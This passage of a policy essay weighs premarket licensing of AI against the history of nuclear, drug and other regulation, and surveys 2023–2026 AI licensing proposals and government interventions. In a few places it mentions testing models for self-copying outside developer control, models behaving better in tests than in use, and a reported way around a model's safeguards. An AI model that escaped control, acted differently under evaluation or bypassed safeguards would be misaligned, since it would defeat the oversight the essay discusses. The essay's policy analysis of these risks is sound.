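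Supporters of nuclear power argue that regulation made reactors unaffordable. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC required design changes at plants that were already half built. Construction had often taken about six years but now commonly took more than ten, while interest on the loans accumulated. Utilities burned more coal instead, and coal smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* argues that European debates often focus on the worst possible accident instead of the average risk, although giving up a low-carbon source often means using a dirtier one. More recently, NuScale spent over $500 million developing a small reactor and getting the NRC to certify the design, and the certification alone took six years. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell 2024), James Pethokoukis uses the shortage of new American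 reactors as a warning about AI rules.

The timing doesn't fit this account very well. The European Environment Agency points out that the decline began before Three Mile Island. American utilities had 191 nuclear projects planned or under way in 1974, and by late 1975 they had deferred 122 of them and canceled nine. They ordered only 11 reactors from 1975 to 1978. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. They cut back on coal plants too, but they cut reactors more because reactors cost more to build.

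Regulators were still partly responsible, since safety and environmental rules were already getting stricter in the early 1970s and added to those costs. A better test is what companies did once they had permission. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large reactors. Companies have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. The owners of another two, in South Carolina, spent about $9 billion before abandoning them in 2017. Nobody started building the other ten, largely because natural gas was cheap. The NRC also certified NuScale's design, but the company's first project collapsed when the expected price of its electricity rose by about half.

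France also licensed its reactors, and it opened more than 50 of them between 1977 and 1999. Its single state-owned utility built a few standard designs many times, while American utilities ordered many different ones. Licensing probably made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, but it can't be the whole reason construction stopped.

Regulation also made nuclear power somewhat safer. About half the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, but the thick containment building that American regulators required kept most of the radioactive material inside. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no such building.

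American nuclear licensing is getting faster. A 2024 law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider the benefits of nuclear power as well as its dangers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In March 2026 the NRC approved construction of TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, about two years after the company applied. TerraPower will still need a license to operate the reactor.

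### The technologies that nobody lists

The argument cites fire, aspirin, electricity and the car because they all did far more good than harm. Examples chosen for that reason can't show how often caution would have been right. A fair list would also include the technologies in the European Environment Agency's case studies.

British factory inspectors reported the dangers of asbestos in 1898, but Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. Workers died in 1924 making the lead additive for gasoline, and doctors warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. American officials allowed sales of leaded gasoline to continue, even though ethanol could also stop engines from knocking. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021.

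These cases support early caution, but not all of them support premarket approval. The FDA approved DES, a synthetic hormone, in 1941. Doctors gave it to millions of pregnant women before researchers found in 1971 that it caused cancer in some of the women's daughters. No test available in 1930 would have shown that CFCs, then new refrigerants, would damage the ozone layer.

The agency's list has the opposite bias to the opponents' list. Every case in its first volume, from 2001, was a warning that governments had missed. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution and received none that they considered suitable. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) filled the gap with a study for the European Environment Agency's second volume. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They counted a case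 as genuine only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence," meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist. Their full list breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
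| Precaution carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three genuine false alarms were swine flu in 1976, a corn disease in 1971 and food irradiation.

The study shows that critics of precaution often used bad examples. Its cases came mostly from a few critics' books and are not a sample of regulations, so it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautions are mistaken. False alarms are also hard to find under the study's definition, which excludes all 32 uncertain cases, including genetically modified crops, and any rule that did more harm than the danger it addressed. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

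Only one of their four false alarms, irradiated bacon, closely resembles a wrongful refusal. In the swine flu and corn cases, the government acted too eagerly by vaccinating 40 million people and encouraging farmers to plant more corn. Saccharin only got a warning label. In 1968 the FDA withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that irradiation at ordinary doses was safe, and the FDA began to allow more uses in 1983. In American government estimates, the benefits were more than twice the costs. Irradiated bacon is a better example than aspirin for opponents of premarket approval, although shoppers' reluctance also kept irradiated food off the shelves.

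### What one refusal can prove

The OECD describes an imaginary regulator with modern scientific knowledge who must decide whether to allow the first steam engine. The regulator might refuse because of global warming, which would also prevent the escape from poverty that industry made possible. In 1800, though, nobody could have foreseen either result. The OECD suggests that instead of simply approving or refusing the engine, the regulator could start with small trials, or allow it and review its effects regularly. Governments eventually did something similar. After many fatal boiler explosions, the US Congress required steamboat inspections in 1838 and made the rules much stricter in 1852.

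Regulators sometimes have to refuse a product, and some refusals will be wrong. One wrong refusal can't settle whether a rule is worth having, as an invented example shows. Suppose inventors propose 100 products, of which 90 would each do 10 units of good and 10 would each do 100 units of harm. A regulator reviews them all at a cost of 1 unit each, and refuses 8 of the harmful products and 9 of the good ones.

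Without the rule, the products do 900 units of good and 1,000 of harm, a net loss of 100. With it, the 81 good products that pass do 810 units of good, and the 2 harmful ones that pass do 200 of harm. The reviews subtract another 100, which leaves a net gain of 510. The first row of the table shows this case, and each of the other rows changes one number.

| | Net result without the rule | Net result with the rule |
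|---|---|---|
| Each harmful product does 100 units of harm | −100 | 510 |
| Each harmful product does only 10 | 800 | 690 |
| As in the first row, but one refused product was worth 1,000 | 890 | 510 |

The regulator wrongly refuses nine products in every row, but the rule does good in the first row and harm in the other two. The third row best supports the opponents of licensing, because a few inventions, such as electricity, are worth far more than the rest. In this example, the refused product would have to be worth more than 620 units, or 62 ordinary products, for the rule to do more harm than good. The figure would be higher if the refusal only delayed the product by a few years, as the red flag law delayed the British car.

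## AI licensing: what is proposed and whether the comparison holds

Most proposals for AI licensing cover only frontier models and would test them for particular dangers. The aspirin argument is strongest against the few that would make developers prove that a product is safe.

### The proposals

AI licensing drew wide attention at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license powerful AI projects and could revoke those licenses. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes his testimony that models should have to pass specific tests, such as one for whether they can copy themselves onto computers outside the developer's control. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, wanted something closer to the FDA. IBM's Christina Montgomery pointed out that existing law already covered many of the dangers. For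 example, a company is liable for discrimination in hiring whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision, as Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* reported.

That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for licensing advanced models. A more cautious 2025 bill from Hawley would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing and fine them at least $1 million a day for refusing, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The department would use the results to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet.

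The 2026 proposals range from mild to very strict. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe frontier models and let companies challenge the decision in court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft, which set a high bar for blocking a model (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

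Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval that same month (Shibu 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He estimated that convincing the FDA about a drug costs roughly a billion dollars, and thought AI companies should face a process at least as demanding. The strictest proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new agency has rules in place (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

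Congress has passed none of these. The table compares their terms, along with those of the Hawaii bill and Hassett's remark.

| Proposal | Who would need permission, and for what | What they would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Developers, for projects above a set level of capability | The model passes tests for specific dangers |
| Marcus, 2023 | Companies, for large-scale release | The benefits outweigh the risks |
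| Blumenthal and Hawley, 2023 | Developers, for advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | They test models, manage risks and report incidents |
| Hawaii bill, 2024 | Companies, for new AI tools offered to consumers | "Affirmative proof of safety" |
| Hassett, May 2026 | Developers, to release models that might create security weaknesses | The model is "proven safe" |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Developers, for work on advanced AI | They follow the new agency's rules; nothing would permit superintelligence |
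| Senate talks, September 2026 | Possibly nobody, but the government could block a release | Still under discussion |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Nobody, but the government could seek to block a model | Nothing, unless there is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Hinton, October 2026 | Companies, to release an AI product | The product is safe |

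The Hawaii bill, which the state did not enact, comes closest to the strong precautionary principle. In a passage that Reason quotes, it endorsed regulating substantial possible risks "even if the supporting evidence is speculative." It covered consumer AI tools in general, so the maker of a recipe app might have had to prove the app harmless.

The Sanders–Casar bill is even stricter in one respect, because it would prohibit building superintelligence whatever the evidence of safety. It defines superintelligence to include systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks," which today's best models arguably do already. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) says the new agency would in effect issue permits for other advanced AI and could keep changing the definition of "advanced."

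Hinton's and Hassett's proposals are harder to classify. "Proven safe" sounds like the strong form, but both men cited the FDA, which approves drugs it knows will harm some patients.

### The White House in 2026

Hassett made his remark while officials were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The White House backed away from the remark the same day. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg, *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). Two weeks later, President Trump canceled the signing of an executive order on AI because he thought it could slow American companies down. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) points out that even that draft was voluntary.

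Trump signed a revised order on June 2 under which companies may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to selected partners. The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement," according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

Ten days later, the government stopped a release anyway. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version with more safeguards (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic turned both models off for all customers. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking, but called the problem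 narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government did not publish the order.

Officials let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again in late June and ended the controls on both models on June 30. Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

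Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, calls these interventions informal licensing. *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Sriram Krishnan, who was then leaving a similar job, said in July that "There will not be an FDA for AI." Both had a point, because the government was deciding who could use new models but had no published standards like the FDA's. Görgen notes that the public can comment on the FDA's rules and companies can challenge its decisions in court. A developer might reasonably prefer a licensing law to a secret letter. Opponents can reply that officials who used export law this way would also apply a licensing law beyond its intended scope.

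### The opponents' case

Ronald Bailey, who made the comparison with fire and the wheel in *Reason*, thinks the precautionary principle amounts to "Never do anything for the first time." He favors Thierer's alternative, which treats new algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and relies on product liability and other existing law. In 2023, Thierer and Chilson called licensing part of a "recipe for technological stagnation." *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* continues their case with more practical objections, which would hold even if aspirin could easily pass today's rules.

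One is delay. The essay misleadingly compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that AI models often stay on the market. Most of a drug's development time goes into laboratory work and trials, and the FDA usually decides within about a year of an application. A 30-day review, as in the June order, would take up 7 to 10 percent of a model's commercial life. The 90 days in the canceled draft would take up 20 to 30 percent, which is a serious delay. Customers could still use older models in the meantime, so they would miss only the improvement.

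Another objection is that AI models have too many uses for anyone to test. Jeremy Howard, a deep learning researcher whom Bailey quotes, compares a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker can't ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. This defeats any rule that requires developers to prevent all misuse, but Altman's tests are narrower. An evaluator can check whether a model helps a beginner make a dangerous virus without studying everything else it can do. However, a model could pass every such test and still be dangerous in a way that nobody tested.

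The essay also argues that licensing favors large companies, because start-ups, universities and open-source developers can't afford the lawyers or withstand the delay. Some supporters of licensing share this worry. Marcus warned the Senate that big companies might capture the regulator. Javorsky, in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that the cost of FDA approval prices many small companies out of drug development. Requiring licenses only above a threshold would help, since a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model wouldn't need a license under Altman's plan. But if the cost of training falls, smaller developers will start to cross a fixed threshold.

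The essay's last objection is that models produce text, so a license to release one looks like a prior restraint on free speech, a requirement to get government permission before speaking. American courts rarely allow prior restraints. In 1999 a federal appeals panel sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein and struck down export licensing for encryption source code on this ground, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. People write source code partly for other people to read, which isn't true of the billions of numbers inside an AI model, so a court could decide an AI case differently. A court could still strike down a licensing law, but the risk depends on how Congress writes it.

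### Medicines, menus and harms that last

Quiggin, who drew the contrast between medicines and restaurant menus, thinks regulators were too permissive with new financial products before the 2008 crisis. He cites genetic engineering as an example of caution that worked. Scientists agreed on early safeguards at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and later research showed fairly convincingly that food from genetically modified crops was as safe as other food.

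Most of the proposals would license frontier models and leave products such as recipe apps alone, and there is a good reason for this. Most AI apps harm few people when they go wrong, and their developers can fix them the next day. A model that can find flaws in the software that runs hospitals could do much more harm, which makes it closer to a medicine.

Quiggin's argument for slowing AI down is weaker. He doubts the predictions of catastrophe, but he would prefer to slow development because he has seen no convincing argument that catastrophe can't happen. Critics could say the same of many new technologies, so his reasoning comes close to the standard that the aspirin and electricity argument refutes.

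He makes a stronger point when he says people should understand the consequences before they become irreversible. Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asks how anyone could recall "bytes" when something goes wrong. Anthropic did almost exactly that in June, when it cut off every customer within about a day. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers faster than a drug maker can pull a drug from pharmacies.

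Her point does apply to models whose files the developer has published, because anyone can keep a copy. It also applies to stolen models and to harm a model does before anyone turns it off. The case for premarket approval is therefore strongest for powerful open models, though some of their developers are among the least able to pay for it.

### What approval needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, have published the most detailed analysis of whether FDA-style approval could work for AI. They examine which features make the FDA's system possible and whether frontier AI shares them. They do not judge whether the FDA is too strict.

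The FDA's veto makes companies test their drugs more than they otherwise would, because the agency is harder to convince than their own managers. Companies also have a reason to behave well, since they will need the agency's approval for future drugs.

For licensing to work, the regulator has to know what the product is and who is making it. It needs tests that measure the main dangers and a way to tell whether companies have run them. It also has to be hard for companies to develop or sell products in secret. Drugs fit these conditions well because a molecule is the same in every pill, companies register it before human trials, and insurers generally won't pay for unapproved treatments.

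Defining the product is much harder for AI than for drugs. After a developer releases a model, other people can train it further or connect it to new tools, and either can make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product that needs its own approval. It would also struggle to combine evidence from different versions, whereas the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same drug.

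The danger can also begin before release. An abandoned drug usually harms no one, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. This raises the question of whether developers should need permission to train a model at all. Some proposals would require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build the next ones. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considers this requirement fairly practical in principle but asks who would decide whether a model is safe enough.

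A deeper problem is that the harms of AI are more uncertain than those of drugs. Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver, and trials can estimate how often a particular drug does so. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the AI harms people have thought of, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Developers look for dangers by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly find what they think to look for. Bank stress tests failed in this way before the 2008 crisis because they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Some models may also behave better in tests than in ordinary use.

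Carpenter and Ezell also warn against adopting the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine AI ending the world.

Harm from AI may also spread between people and across borders. If one country licenses models strictly, developers can move to another, and their models could still harm people in the country they left. International agreement therefore matters more for AI than for drugs. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging, since European regulators once had weaker standards than the FDA but raised them instead of competing to be the most lenient.

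Enforcement is difficult even for the FDA. It obtained commitments for 85 follow-up studies when it approved new drugs in 2008, but five years later companies had completed only 26. AI developers reveal much less about their work than drug companies or banks do.

Some features of frontier AI would help a regulator. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and it takes huge data centers that are hard to hide. Approval could become workable if that remains true and tests improve.

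These are good reasons to reject an "FDA for AI" for now, and none of them depends on whether aspirin would be approved today. The aspirin argument is that regulators would wrongly refuse useful technologies, but these reasons also suggest that a regulator with poor tests might just as easily approve a dangerous model, which could give the public false confidence in it. The remedy is better testing, which a general objection to caution does nothing to encourage.

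### Lessons from the FDA

The AI Now Institute, which favors stronger regulation of AI companies, also considers "an FDA for AI" too crude an idea. It argues that FDA methods suit AI products with a specific use, because a regulator can check whether those products are safe and effective. The FDA already reviews medical devices that use AI. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for regulating the general models underneath such products.

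Something like AI licensing may already be on the way in the United States. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision.

The institute's most useful lesson is that regulators need evidence of a model's benefits to judge whether they justify its risks. The FDA requires evidence that a drug works, while most AI proposals cover only safety. Opponents of licensing should want evidence of benefits too, because their case depends on how much good a delayed model would have done.

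Another lesson is that approval rules produce knowledge, since drug companies learned much more about how their products worked once they needed evidence to sell them. The FDA has the most power before a product goes on sale, and its record of dealing with problems afterward is worse. But the institute criticizes the FDA's reliance on fees from the companies it regulates, because the fees give those companies influence over the agency.

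Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulation could develop gradually, as drug regulation did between 1906 and 1962. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes early steps by California, New York and Illinois, which have passed laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Hawley's 2025 bill would take the next step by requiring tests before Congress decides whether to require approval. But a gradual approach can mean that some rules come only after a disaster. Congress required safety reviews for drugs only after the sulfanilamide poisonings, and a first AI disaster could be far worse.
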